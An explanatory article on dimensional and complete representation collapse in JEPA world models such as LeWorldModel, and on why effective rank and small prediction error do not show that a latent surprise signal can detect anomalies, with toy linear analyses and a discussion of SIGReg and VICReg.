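# Dimensional collapse and effective rank: can they show that a latent surprise signal still works?

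## What are latent surprise and representation collapse?

Latent surprise is a number that measures how far a model's prediction was from the actual outcome, where both are vectors inside the model rather than raw data such as pixels. The models discussed here are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family of neural networks that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA turns each observation, such as a video frame, into a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called its embedding. It learns by predicting the embedding of what comes next or of a hidden part of the input. After training, a large error suggests an event that the training data gave no reason to expect, so researchers use the size of the error to flag such events.

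Representation collapse is the best-known way for such training to fail. The embeddings lose their variety, in the extreme until every input yields the same vector, and forecasting becomes easy even if the model has learned nothing about the scene. The usual check for collapse measures how many directions the embeddings still vary in, typically summarized as effective rank. It is less clear whether a healthy effective rank also means that the latent surprise signal works, since that depends on what each part of the model computes.

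### The path of one frame

The easiest example is a small JEPA with few optional parts, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained on simulated control tasks in *LeWorldModel*. In one task, PushT, a blue dot pushes a T-shaped block around a plane, and each frame is a 224 by 224 pixel image.

The frame first enters the encoder, a Vision Transformer, which is a network that cuts an image into square patches and relates them to one another. The encoder condenses the frame's 256 patches, about 150,000 colour values in total, into one vector of 192 numbers. A small network called the projector then maps that vector into the space on which the training loss acts. The result is the frame's embedding, $z_t$.

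The predictor, a second and larger transformer, then takes the embeddings of the current frame and the two before it, along with the agent's actions, and predicts the next embedding, $\hat z_{t+1}$. The same encoder and projector turn the actual next frame into its embedding, $z_{t+1}$. Training adjusts all the networks jointly to bring $\hat z_{t+1}$ and $z_{t+1}$ closer together.

Projectors are common well beyond JEPAs. Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*, describe a projector as usually two or three layers placed after the encoder and discarded once training ends. Either the vector before the projector or the one after it may be called the "embedding", but one can collapse without the other. The *Cookbook* illustrates methods whose vectors collapse to varying degrees after the projector but not before it. For a surprise signal, the relevant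 vector is the one used in the comparison, which in LeWorldModel is the projected one.

Many JEPAs have a further part, the target encoder. I-JEPA, the image model of *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), has a context encoder that processes only the visible patches of an image and a target encoder that supplies the embeddings to be forecast. The target encoder does not learn by gradient descent. After each training step its weights $\bar\theta$ move a little towards the context encoder's weights $\theta$:

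$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta ,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that the target encoder is a slowly trailing average of the other. Designers use this lag to steady training and to ward off collapse, though, as Maes and colleagues remark, the theory of why it helps is still thin. LeWorldModel does without it. One encoder supplies both the material for the forecast and the answer against which training marks the forecast.

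### The surprise score

Once such a model exists, the score costs almost nothing extra:

$$S_{t+1} = d(\hat z_{t+1},\, z_{t+1}),$$

the distance $d$ between the predicted embedding and the observed one. The choice of distance varies. LeWorldModel's training loss is the squared Euclidean distance. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, took the sum of absolute differences in V-JEPA, a video model with a trailing target encoder. They gave the model a stretch of frames, had it forecast the embeddings of the frames that followed, recorded the error, and slid the window along the clip two frames at a time. To compare two nearly identical clips they averaged the errors over the clip. To judge a clip on its own they took the largest error, because an average also picks up how complicated the scene is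 in general.

The idea comes from developmental psychology, where experimenters show infants a possible and an impossible event and time how long they look at each. It is attractive for anomaly detection because nobody has to collect or label anomalies, which may be rare or hard to predict. The model can train on ordinary footage, and an event that breaks the regularities in that footage should raise its prediction error. In tests by Garrido and colleagues, V-JEPA picked out the physically impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simulated videos, without any training on the benchmark.

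The other advantage is that the model never has to reconstruct pixels. A model that predicts pixels is penalized for every flickering leaf it gets wrong, and these errors can hide the error that matters. An encoder can leave such details out of its embeddings. In the same tests, VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did barely better than untrained networks. The two models were also trained on different data, so the gap is not purely due to predicting pixels instead of embeddings.

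Garrido and colleagues' raw surprise scores, though, barely differed between possible and impossible clips. When they tested object permanence (things do not vanish), the average was 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones, with a spread of 0.012 to 0.016 within each group. Comparing matched pairs worked so well because everything else in the two clips cancelled out. A surprise score has no natural scale, so it can only be called small relative to a baseline from the same model on similar material.

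Unlike a model that predicts pixels, whose targets come from the camera, a model that predicts embeddings gets its targets from its own encoder, so training can change the targets as well as the predictions.

### LeWorldModel and its four tasks

Maes and colleagues published LeWorldModel in March 2026, and much later work on collapse builds on it, partly because it is cheap: 15 million parameters, trainable on one graphics processor in a few hours. Its loss has two terms,

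$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second, SIGReg, is an anti-collapse regulariser that pushes the distribution of embeddings $Z$ towards a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 by default and is in practice the only setting to tune. PLDM, the closest earlier model that learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels, needs seven loss terms.

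The training data are recorded episodes of images and actions, without rewards or task labels. Besides PushT, there are three tasks. In TwoRoom, a red dot must get from one room to another through a single door. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a given pose in a plane. In Cube, the only three-dimensional task, a robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down at a target position. To act, the system encodes an image of the goal and searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal's embedding. Planning and the surprise score both depend on distances between embeddings, so researchers often use planning success to test the quality of the embeddings.

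### Covariance and principal directions

Collapse concerns the shape of a cloud of points, and two dimensions are enough to show it. Suppose each embedding had only two coordinates, so that every frame was a dot on a sheet of graph paper and a thousand frames made a cloud. If the cloud is round, the dots vary equally in every direction. If it is shaped like a cigar lying at 45 degrees across the sheet, they vary a lot along its length and very little across its width.

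The covariance matrix puts this shape into numbers. For $N$ embeddings $z_i$ with mean $\bar z$ it is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{\top}.$$

The diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how far two coordinates rise and fall together. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the principal directions of the cloud: for the cigar, its long axis and its short one. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Take

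$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 across it. If we squeeze the cigar-shaped cloud into a line and stretch it slightly, so that every entry of the matrix becomes 5, the eigenvalues become 10 and 0. The points now vary in only one direction, but each coordinate still has a variance of 5, so checking the coordinates one at a time would not reveal the change.

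The arithmetic is the same with 192 coordinates, although the cloud can't be drawn. The embedding spectrum is the sorted list of eigenvalues, and effective rank summarizes that list as a single number.

### Three failures in one scene

In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) built a scene simple enough to show what can go wrong. A white ball starts with some velocity and bounces off the walls on its own. A red ball moves only when an action pushes it. The task is to bring the red ball to a green target without hitting the white one, so a useful embedding has to encode both balls' positions. Zhu and colleagues trained a scaled-down version of LeWorldModel on this scene, with embeddings of 128 numbers.

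Without a regulariser, training ended in complete collapse: the encoder gave nearly the same embedding to every frame, wherever the balls were. On the graph paper, the cloud has shrunk to a dot, and every eigenvalue is close to zero. Training on prediction error alone does not discourage this. As *CF-JEPA* (2026), a later study based on LeWorldModel, points out, an encoder that returns a constant brings the error to zero. It also removes all information about the environment. Adding SIGReg prevented complete collapse in the two-ball scene, but a regulariser does not always work. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that the plain model stayed collapsed with SIGReg at a third of its default weight and at three times the default.

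Dimensional collapse is a milder condition in which the embeddings differ from frame to frame, but only along a few of the available directions. In the two-ball scene, for example, an encoder might record only the white ball's horizontal position and copy it into all 128 coordinates, each with its own scale factor. Every coordinate would vary between frames, but all the embeddings would lie on one straight line, so their covariance matrix would have one positive eigenvalue and 127 zeros. Balestriero and colleagues describe dimensional collapse as redundancy between coordinates, and this encoder is the extreme case.

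In practice, collapse can be partial. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR, an image model that pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of one picture and pushes apart those of different pictures. After 100 passes through ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they computed the covariance matrix of the 128-number embeddings on held-out images. Some of its eigenvalues had dropped to zero. Pushing embeddings apart had prevented complete collapse, but the embeddings still did not fill the whole space.

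A lazy encoder passes both of these checks. Its embeddings are well spread but omit a variable that matters. Zhu and colleagues found this in the two-ball scene with SIGReg on. For pairs of frames, they measured the rank correlation between the distance separating the two embeddings and the distance each ball had moved. It was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball, which the system has to steer. The embeddings varied enough to satisfy the regulariser, but that variation was almost unrelated to the red ball's movement.

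A near-zero correlation with embedding distance does not prove that a variable is missing from the embedding, because the variable may be encoded with too little variance to affect the distance much. In Zhu and colleagues' results for Reacher and Cube, LeWorldModel had correlations of 0.02 or less but planning success rates of about 85% and 66%. In the two-ball scene, however, planning failed too, with the baseline model succeeding in only 1.1% of trials at the shortest horizon they tried. Whether a variable is missing or only weakly encoded matters less for an alarm, because the surprise score is a distance between embeddings. If the red ball jumped across the room, an encoder that barely registers its position would give the next frame almost the same embedding as it would have without the jump.

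Researchers use "collapse" in different ways. Maes and colleagues write of "temporal collapse" when successive embeddings of an episode fall along a nearly straight path, which they think helps planning. Zhu and colleagues say that the latent spaces for Reacher and Cube "collapse", meaning that the distance correlations vanish. Neither usage implies that the embeddings have lost directions, as measured by their spectrum.

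A low value of $S$ has several possible causes. The model may have predicted the scene correctly, using embeddings that capture what matters in it. The embeddings may vary so little that no prediction could be far off. Or the event may have changed something that the encoder does not capture. The score alone does not separate these cases, so an operator has to know which one applies before reading a low score as "nothing unusual happened".

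## Why can collapse make prediction error small for almost any input?

If the red ball jumped, the lazy encoder's surprise score would barely rise. Dimensional collapse can hide events in the same way. Treating the encoder as a matrix is the easiest way to see how much of an anomaly it preserves.

### An anomaly seen through a linear encoder

Let each observation be a vector $x$ of $D$ numbers, and let the encoder compute $z = Wx$. Suppose $W$ keeps $r$ perpendicular directions of the input at their original scale and sends every other direction to zero. If $r = D$, the encoder loses no information, and if $r$ is small, this is the simplest case of dimensional collapse.

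Now let an anomaly add a vector $d$ to the next frame. An object might vanish, for example. The frames before it were normal, so the forecast $\hat z$ is the same as it would have been anyway. On a normal frame the latent error is $e = z - \hat z$. On the anomalous frame it is

$$(z + Wd) - \hat z = e + Wd .$$

The anomaly reaches the score only through $Wd$. If $d$ lies wholly in the dropped directions, then $Wd = 0$ and the error is exactly what a normal frame would have produced. If $d$ lies wholly in the retained directions, it passes through at full length. For an anomaly that points in a random direction, each of the $D$ perpendicular directions carries an equal share of its squared length on average, so

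$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wd\rVert^2 = \frac{r}{D}\,\lVert d\rVert^2 .$$

Complete collapse is the case $r = 0$. *SJEPA* (Huang, 2026), a paper on JEPAs whose predictor is a short formula, proves that a constant encoder brings the error to zero even in a nonlinear model. The predictor can just copy its input, because the input and the target are the same constant vector.

### The size of the effect

An alarm has to separate anomalous frames from normal ones, so what matters is the rise in the score compared with its ordinary variation. Suppose the normal error in each retained direction is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The score $S = \lVert e\rVert^2$ then has mean $r$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2r}$ on normal frames. An anomaly raises its mean by $\lVert Wd\rVert^2$. For a random direction, the average rise divided by the normal standard deviation is

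$$\frac{(r/D)\,\lVert d\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2r}} = \frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{D}\sqrt{\frac{r}{2}} .$$

For an anomaly that lies wholly in the retained directions, it is $\lVert d\rVert^2/\sqrt{2r}$. The table gives this value for $D = 100$ and $\lVert d\rVert^2 = 25$. Its last column gives the approximate share of such anomalies that would trigger an alarm set to go off on 1% of normal frames.

| Encoder and anomaly | Rise in mean score | Normal standard deviation | Ratio | Share caught |
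|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=100$, any direction | 25 | 14.1 | 1.77 | 26% |
| $r=4$, random direction | 1 | 2.83 | 0.35 | 3% |
| $r=4$, wholly retained | 25 | 2.83 | 8.8 | 96% |
| $r=4$, wholly dropped | 0 | 2.83 | 0 | 1% |

Low rank mostly hurts detection of anomalies that could point in any direction. With four directions left, the detector catches about 3% of them, hardly better than the 1% it would flag by chance. But it catches an anomaly that lies in those four directions far better than a detector with a full-rank encoder does, because the anomaly has to stand out against ordinary error from only four directions instead of 100.

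The rank-$r$ encoder has the higher ratio whenever more than $\sqrt{r/D}$ of the anomaly's squared length falls in the retained directions. Here that threshold is 20%, and a random anomaly puts only 4% there on average. A low rank therefore hurts an alarm meant to catch unforeseen events, but may help one meant to catch a known kind of fault. For example, if a camera watches a conveyor belt and its encoder has kept little besides the belt's speed, it would be excellent at detecting a stalled belt but would miss a spanner lying on it.

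The spectrum of the embeddings shows how many directions are retained, but not which changes in the scene they correspond to. This is true even when all directions are retained, as the lazy encoder showed. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) proves that two penalties, which force embedding coordinates to vary and to be uncorrelated, rule out both kinds of collapse on the training batch when both penalties reach zero. According to the same passage, the representation may still be insensitive to differences that matter for the task.

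Real encoders, unlike this toy example, are nonlinear. For a small change in the frame, the encoder's matrix of partial derivatives at that frame replaces $W$, so the dropped directions can change from one frame to the next. For a large anomaly, unlike anything in training, even that approximation may fail, and the embedding could move a long way or hardly at all.

The other difference is that $D$ is very large. Even without any collapse, LeWorldModel's 192 numbers keep at most about 0.13% of the pixel directions, by design. The $D$ that matters to an operator is the number of independent ways the scene can change that someone would want to know about.

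### The opposite blind spot of reconstruction

Older anomaly detectors often compress an input, rebuild it, and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly signal. For a linear model, this error is the part of the input outside the retained directions. If the model retains four of 100 directions, an anomaly of squared length 25 in a random direction would add, on average, 24 to the squared reconstruction error and 1 to the squared latent error.

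The two methods therefore fail in opposite places. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) analyses reconstruction detectors whose learned subspace is larger than the one the normal data occupy. The model can perfectly rebuild an anomaly inside the surplus part, so the reconstruction error is zero. Shrinking the subspace helps until it becomes too small for the normal data, and then ordinary inputs also produce errors.

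When prediction error is measured in latent space, whatever the encoder drops adds nothing to the error. Shrinking the subspace therefore hides more anomalies, and the error on normal inputs does not reveal this. So the usual advice to give autoencoders a tight bottleneck does not carry over to JEPAs.

### Lost scale and lost directions

An encoder that has lost no information can also produce a small latent error. Multiplying every embedding by 0.001 and adjusting the predictor to match makes each error vector a thousand times shorter and each squared error a million times smaller. The anomaly's contribution shrinks by the same factor as the normal variation, so every ratio in the table stays the same. An operator who refits the threshold on normal footage gets the same alarms as before.

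Prediction does not determine the scale of the embeddings. Huang shows that if a model predicts its embeddings perfectly, you can apply any invertible map to them, adjust the predictor to match, and the predictions will still be perfect. Rescaling is the simplest such map. When predictions are imperfect, shrinking the embeddings in this way lowers the squared-error loss, even though the rescaled model is just as informative as the original.

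If an operator keeps a threshold from an earlier version of the model, every score may now fall below it, and the alarm will never go off. A similar problem affects comparisons between models. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026), which tests surprise on clips from outdoor robots, reports "separation", the mean squared error on perturbed clips minus the mean on plausible ones. It relies on separation because both models were already near the ceiling on classification accuracy. Doubling the scale of a model's embeddings would quadruple its separation without making it any better at telling the clips apart. Dividing separation by the spread of scores on normal clips would remove the problem.

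Shrinkage does become irreversible once the differences between embeddings are too small for the number format to represent. Near 1, 32-bit numbers are about one ten-millionth apart, and 16-bit numbers are about one thousandth apart. If the embeddings cluster around a constant vector with coordinates near 1 and differ from it by only 0.00001, 16-bit storage rounds the differences away. In 32 bits, some of the signal survives, mixed with rounding noise from every layer of the network.

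Lost directions cause a different problem. When $Wd = 0$, anomalous and normal frames have the same distribution of scores, and no threshold or rescaling can separate them because the information is lost before the score is computed. A trained model can have both problems at once, and you cannot tell from a small error alone how much each contributes.

### LeWorldModel without its regulariser

The most direct evidence that collapse produces tiny errors in trained networks comes from removing SIGReg, the anti-collapse term in LeWorldModel's loss. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for all four of the model's tasks and measured the squared latent error five model steps ahead, each covering five simulator steps. Without SIGReg, the error fell to between 1.8 and 2.5 millionths, more than four orders of magnitude below that of the healthy models.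 Judged by prediction error alone, the collapsed models would therefore look far better than the healthy ones.

They could barely plan. The table compares their success rates with two baselines from *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often an agent reaches the goal by acting at random or by doing nothing.

| Task | Without SIGReg | Healthy model | Random actions | No action |
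|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 2% | 92% | 1.3% | 0% |
| TwoRoom | 40% | 88% | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| Reacher | 18% | 55.6% | 12.0% | 3.3% |
| Cube | 48% | 74% | 44.0% | 42.7% |

The 48% on Cube is weak evidence of partial competence, because an agent that never moves scores 42.7%. Fu and colleagues traced the high score for doing nothing to the success rule, which checks only whether the cube is within 4 centimetres of its target. Over a short horizon, the cube often starts there. When they also required the gripper to be in the right place, the score for doing nothing dropped to 2.7%.

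The baselines come from a different set of runs, possibly with different settings, so small gaps between the columns mean little. Min and colleagues also caution that most of the checkpoints had a single run of 50 episodes, while the healthy Reacher model had a later evaluation over five random seeds, and they treat the result as descriptive. With 50 episodes, a success rate of 18% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The drop from 92% to 2% on PushT is too big for sampling noise to explain, but one can't say with confidence that the collapsed Reacher model beats random actions.

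These failures indicate that more than scale was lost. The planner picks actions by distance to the goal's embedding, so shrinking every distance by the same factor would not have changed its choices. The encoder must also have dropped the relevant directions, or the forecasts became poor relative to the little variation that remained, or rounding noise swamped that variation.

### Reading the collapsed embeddings

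Fu and colleagues used linear probes to examine a LeWorldModel trained on PushT without SIGReg. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a known quantity from frozen embeddings, and its $R^2$ is the share of that quantity's variance it explains. Every probe scored 0.00 without SIGReg, whereas with SIGReg the probes scored 0.95 for the block's position and angle and 0.80 for the agent's state.

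The probe's score of zero could mean only that the embeddings shrank, not that they lost directions. Fu and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and a probe needs enormous weights to read a quantity from embeddings that vary by a thousandth of their usual amount. The penalty may prevent such weights unless the embeddings are rescaled first. But planning also failed on the same task, which shrinkage alone would not cause, so it seems more likely that the embeddings lost the relevant information.

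The collapsed model had an effective rank of 16.23, against 94.20 for the healthy model, but 16.23 is not especially low. Fu and colleagues' own model, LeWAM, adds a loss for predicting the agent's actions. When they trained it without SIGReg, its effective rank on PushT was 10.94, yet its probes scored 0.88 for the block and 0.85 for the agent, and it reached the goal in 72% of planning trials. On Cube, the same variant had an effective rank of 8.00, a probe score of 0.99 for the cube and 99.3% planning success.

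So the model with the higher effective rank was the one that had collapsed. Effective rank depends on the relative sizes of the variances, not their total, as Huang also points out, so a nearly constant embedding can have a high effective rank if its remaining variation is spread over many directions. In the Cube result, as in the third row of the worked example, the embedding has few effective directions, but they carry the information the task requires.

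### Error against spread in a pendulum model

Huang's experiment lets us compare the prediction error with the spread of the embeddings. Huang simulated a pendulum and mixed its angle and momentum into noisy observations of 32 numbers each. The encoder compresses each observation into an embedding of two numbers, and the predictor is a formula built from a small library of terms.

The regularised model keeps both coordinates varying. For the "collapse diagnostic", Huang removed the regulariser and the multi-step part of the loss, and in all three runs the learned formula predicted no change. The third model is a control whose encoder is built to start out constant.

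| Model | Squared latent error | Smallest coordinate standard deviation | Total variance | Error as share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised | 5.81 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.087 | 2.406 | 0.024% |
| Collapse diagnostic | 4.15 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0137 | 6.53 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.064% |
| Constant control | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.69 × 10⁻⁵ | below 10⁻⁸ | at least 7% |

The last column roughly divides error by variance; it is approximate because Huang measured error on test data and variance on training data. Ranking the models by this ratio reverses their order. The diagnostic's error is 1,400 times smaller than the regularised model's, but more than twice as large relative to the variation each model has to predict. The constant control has the smallest error and by far the largest relative error.

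Dividing by the variance in this way reveals a loss of scale but not what the remaining variation contains. The diagnostic's two coordinates both shrank, but the figures above are compatible with coordinates that still accurately represent the pendulum's state at a smaller scale and with coordinates that both carry the same single variable. In the first case, an alarm would work after recalibration, while in the second it would miss some events entirely.

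Huang notes that the diagnostic is not a matched ablation, because it removes two parts of the loss at once. SJEPA also rewards simple formulas, and the simplest is "nothing changes", which creates a pressure toward collapse that LeWorldModel lacks. The experiment shows that the shortcut is reachable, but the size of the effect is not evidence of what is typical for JEPAs.

### From planning to alarms

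None of these three ablations included an anomaly test. Min et al. and Fu et al. measured planning and probes, and Huang measured the error and the spread of the embeddings. Maes et al. did run a surprise test on LeWorldModel, with objects that teleport or change colour, but they used the model trained with SIGReg. *SC-JEPA* (2026) describes complete or partial collapse as the main obstacle to using JEPAs to detect early signs of a fault in time-series data. That is a reason to compare detection in collapsed and non-collapsed models, but it doesn't establish how much a given degree of collapse reduces detection.

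Planning success is an imperfect substitute because a planner and an alarm use the latent error differently. A planner compares the predicted outcomes of different actions, while an alarm compares one prediction with what then happened. In healthy models, Min and colleagues ran many action sequences from the same starting state and split the latent error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differed between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting the part that differed improved the choice of actions more. An alarm that sums squared errors gives both parts their full weight, so planning may improve without the alarm improving, or the reverse.

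Under complete collapse, every frame gets the same embedding, so planning and detection both fail. The near-random scores on PushT are therefore good reason to expect an alarm built on that model to fail too. Under dimensional collapse, planning could succeed while detection fails. LeWAM without SIGReg plans almost perfectly on Cube with an effective rank of 8, so its embedding must retain the positions of the cube and the arm. Its planning score doesn't show whether the embedding would change if a second cube appeared or the lights went out.

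## How does collapse arise in training, and what do preventive losses constrain?

A constant encoder has zero prediction error, but that alone does not explain why training would produce one. Because gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, it leads to collapse only if, starting from an ordinary encoder, each small reduction in the output's variation lowers the error. A model with a single feature is enough to show that this happens.

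### The pull towards a constant

Suppose a feature of the scene has the value $x$ now and $y$ one step later. Both have variance 1, and $y$ equals $0.9x$ plus noise of variance 0.19. The encoder multiplies the feature by a weight $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. The mean squared latent error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(pwx - wy)^2 = w^2\left[(p-0.9)^2 + 0.19\right].$$

The predictor can remove the first term in the bracket by learning $p = 0.9$, but it cannot predict noise. After that, the error can fall only if $w$ shrinks, so gradient descent reduces $w$ to zero.

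A more predictable feature shrinks more slowly. Suppose a second feature has a correlation of 0.995 between steps and a noise variance of 0.01. If the predictor stays at its best value for both features, the second weight is still at about 79% of its starting value when the first has fallen to 1%. At that point the embeddings have nearly lost one direction and kept the other. In this model, dimensional collapse is a stage on the way to complete collapse.

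The same pressure makes JEPAs attractive because it leads the encoder to drop unpredictable detail, such as flickering leaves. But the prediction error does not stop the encoder from dropping more information once that detail is gone.

### Two causes in contrastive learning

In the classic analysis of dimensional collapse, Jing and colleagues studied SimCLR-style training, which pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart. They found two causes of collapse that remain even with this separation.

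The first is strong augmentation, meaning the random crops and colour changes that produce two copies of one picture. For a linear encoder $z = Wx$, they showed that the weights evolve as

$$\dot W = W(\hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1),$$

where $\hat\Sigma_0$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between pictures and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between copies of the same picture. In any direction where the copies differ more than the pictures do, the bracket is negative and the weights shrink. They checked this in a simulation with 16 input directions and noise in only eight of them. When the noise was strong, some of the singular values of $W$ vanished.

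The second cause, called implicit regularisation, appears even with weak augmentation, but only in networks with more than one layer. In a two-layer linear network, the two weight matrices align, so that each direction has a strength $\sigma_1$ in the first layer and a matching strength $\sigma_2$ in the second. Each strength grows at a rate proportional to itself times the square of the other. If the two are equal, the rate is proportional to $\sigma^3$, so a direction that starts at a tenth of another's strength grows a thousand times more slowly. The strong directions outgrow the weak ones, and the covariance matrix ends up close to low rank, although no term in the loss rewards low rank.

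Both proofs cover linear networks with a contrastive loss, so they are only a guide to JEPAs. In a video model, the unpredictable part of the change between frames acts much like augmentation, as in the one-feature example. The second cause comes from depth and is plausible in any deep encoder.

Jing and colleagues also compared SimCLR with and without a projector. The encoder's output collapsed along some dimensions only when there was no projector. That is a good reason to apply the loss after a projector, but the loss then does not directly constrain the encoder's output.

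### Stop-gradient and moving averages

The oldest remedies leave the loss alone and change how training responds to it. With a stop-gradient, training treats the target embedding as a fixed number when it computes the update, so the encoder gets no credit for moving the target closer to the forecast. In the one-feature model, $w$ then changes at a rate proportional to

$$p\,w\,(0.9 - p).$$

The encoder weight now grows if $p$ is below 0.9 and shrinks if $p$ is above 0.9. It is no longer always pulled towards zero, but no term sets how much the embeddings should vary.

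Whether the model collapses depends on its initial weights. If the predictor learns at the same rate as the encoder, $w^2 - p^2$ stays constant during training. Starting from $w = p = 0.5$, both weights settle at 0.9. Starting from $w = 0.5$ and $p = 1.5$, the encoder weight $w$ reaches zero while $p$ is still about 1.41, so the model collapses.

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, worked out a version of this for many directions at once, with masked inputs and a trailing target encoder. They asked whether a small departure from the collapsed state grows or dies out. For each direction, a "drive" $\gamma$ comes from the agreement between the forecast and the target, and a "decay" $\sigma$ comes from the size of the predictor and of the visible input. In the one-feature model, $\gamma = 0.9p$ and $\sigma = p^2$. The growth rate $\lambda$ solves

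$$\lambda^2 + (\beta+\sigma)\lambda + \beta\sigma(1-\mu) = 0, \qquad \mu = \gamma/\sigma,$$

where $\beta$ is the speed at which the target encoder follows the other. If $\mu$ exceeds 1, one solution is positive and the direction escapes collapse. Otherwise it dies out.

The moving average enters only through $\beta$, which cannot change the sign of the last term. At least when $\gamma$ is real, it therefore affects how fast collapse happens but not whether it happens. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the departure decays at a rate of 0.29 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.005 for $\beta = 0.01$. In this example, a slow target encoder makes collapse about sixty times slower without preventing it, so a short training run could look healthy even as collapse proceeds.

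To test the theory, De Melo Costa and colleagues trained more than 800 small JEPAs on tabular data, varying the initial size of the predictor and the share of the input it could use. The number of directions with $\mu > 1$ had a correlation of about 0.91 with the effective rank of the embeddings on two datasets and 0.62 on a third, where several leading directions had nearly equal variance and were hard to tell apart.

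In the group with the most visible input, going from small to large predictors cut the final effective rank from 16.3 to 5.9 and normalised test accuracy from 0.87 to 0.59. The training loss also fell, from 0.098 to 0.031, even though the models were worse.

The theory is linear and describes only the start of training. Only experiments support extending it to image models, though they have been fairly successful. Starting the predictor close to the identity, as the theory favours, raised I-JEPA's linear-probe accuracy from 25.2% to 31.7% in a shortened ImageNet run, while adding SIGReg raised it to 29.2%. The theory does not cover LeWorldModel, which has neither a stop-gradient nor a trailing target and relies only on its regulariser to prevent collapse.

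In the same linear model, SIGReg and VICReg both lower the threshold that $\mu$ must exceed, by an amount that depends on their strength, while weight decay raises it. The two regularisers therefore have much the same effect near collapse, but they place different constraints on embeddings that have already spread out.

### Variance and covariance: VICReg

VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularisation, adds two penalties to the prediction error. For a batch of embeddings with $d$ coordinates they are

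$$V = \frac1d\sum_{j}\max(0,\,1-s_j), \qquad K = \frac1d\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2,$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $j$ and $C$ is the covariance matrix. $V$ is zero once every coordinate has a standard deviation of at least 1, which rules out complete collapse.

For the cigar-shaped cloud with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4, $V$ is zero and $K$ is 16. Squeezing the cloud into a line, so that every entry of $C$ becomes 5, leaves $V$ at zero and raises $K$ to 25. Only the covariance term penalizes dimensional collapse. When both terms are zero, $C$ is diagonal with entries of at least 1, so the cloud varies in every direction.

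Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPHERE-JEPA* that VICReg constrains only low-order statistics. Very different clouds of embeddings can share a covariance matrix. If an encoder with two coordinates places a quarter of all frames at each corner of the square $(\pm1, \pm1)$, the variance and covariance penalties are both zero and the effective rank is 2, the maximum, yet the encoder has only sorted the frames into four groups. With 192 coordinates, 193 suitably placed points are enough to satisfy both penalties.

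### Random projections: SIGReg

SIGReg comes from LeJEPA, an image model that Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published in 2025. SIGReg constrains the whole distribution of the embeddings. At each training step, it draws random unit vectors $a$ and projects every embedding $z_j$ onto each one, giving the numbers $x_j = a^\top z_j$. For each vector, it measures how far these numbers are from a standard normal distribution, then averages the results over all the vectors.

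The justification is the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which a distribution's one-dimensional projections, taken over all directions, determine it completely. So the only distribution whose projection is standard normal in every direction is the isotropic Gaussian with variance 1 in each direction and no correlations.

To compare the numbers with a normal distribution, SIGReg uses the Epps–Pulley statistic, which Nicollier and colleagues give as

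$$\mathrm{EP} = N\int \left|\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N e^{itx_j} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\,dt .$$

The average inside the bars is the empirical characteristic function of the projected numbers. For a standard normal distribution, it would equal $e^{-t^2/2}$. The weight $w(t)$ reduces the contribution of large $t$.

If all embeddings sit at the origin, the average is 1 for every $t$, so there is always a gap and complete collapse always incurs a penalty. The four-corner cloud is penalized too. Its projection onto the first axis has only the values 1 and −1, and the average is $\cos t$. At $t = 2$ that is −0.42, while a standard normal distribution would give 0.14.

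The theorem requires testing all directions, but training can sample only some. Suppose a Gaussian cloud in 192 dimensions has lost half of them and doubled its variance in the rest from 1 to 2. Its variance along a random direction is still 1, give or take 0.1, so each test yields only a small penalty. These penalties add up because training samples new directions at every step, but they discourage the loss of some dimensions much less than they discourage complete collapse.

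Neither regulariser specifies what the variation should represent, which is how the lazy encoder in the two-ball scene could satisfy SIGReg.

### Is an isotropic Gaussian the right target?

LeJEPA's argument for the Gaussian assumes that nobody knows in advance what the embeddings will be used for. Someone will fit a simple model to them, such as a penalised linear regression, and the designer wants to minimise the worst-case error. For linear regression with the total variance fixed, this requires minimising the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, so all eigenvalues must be equal.

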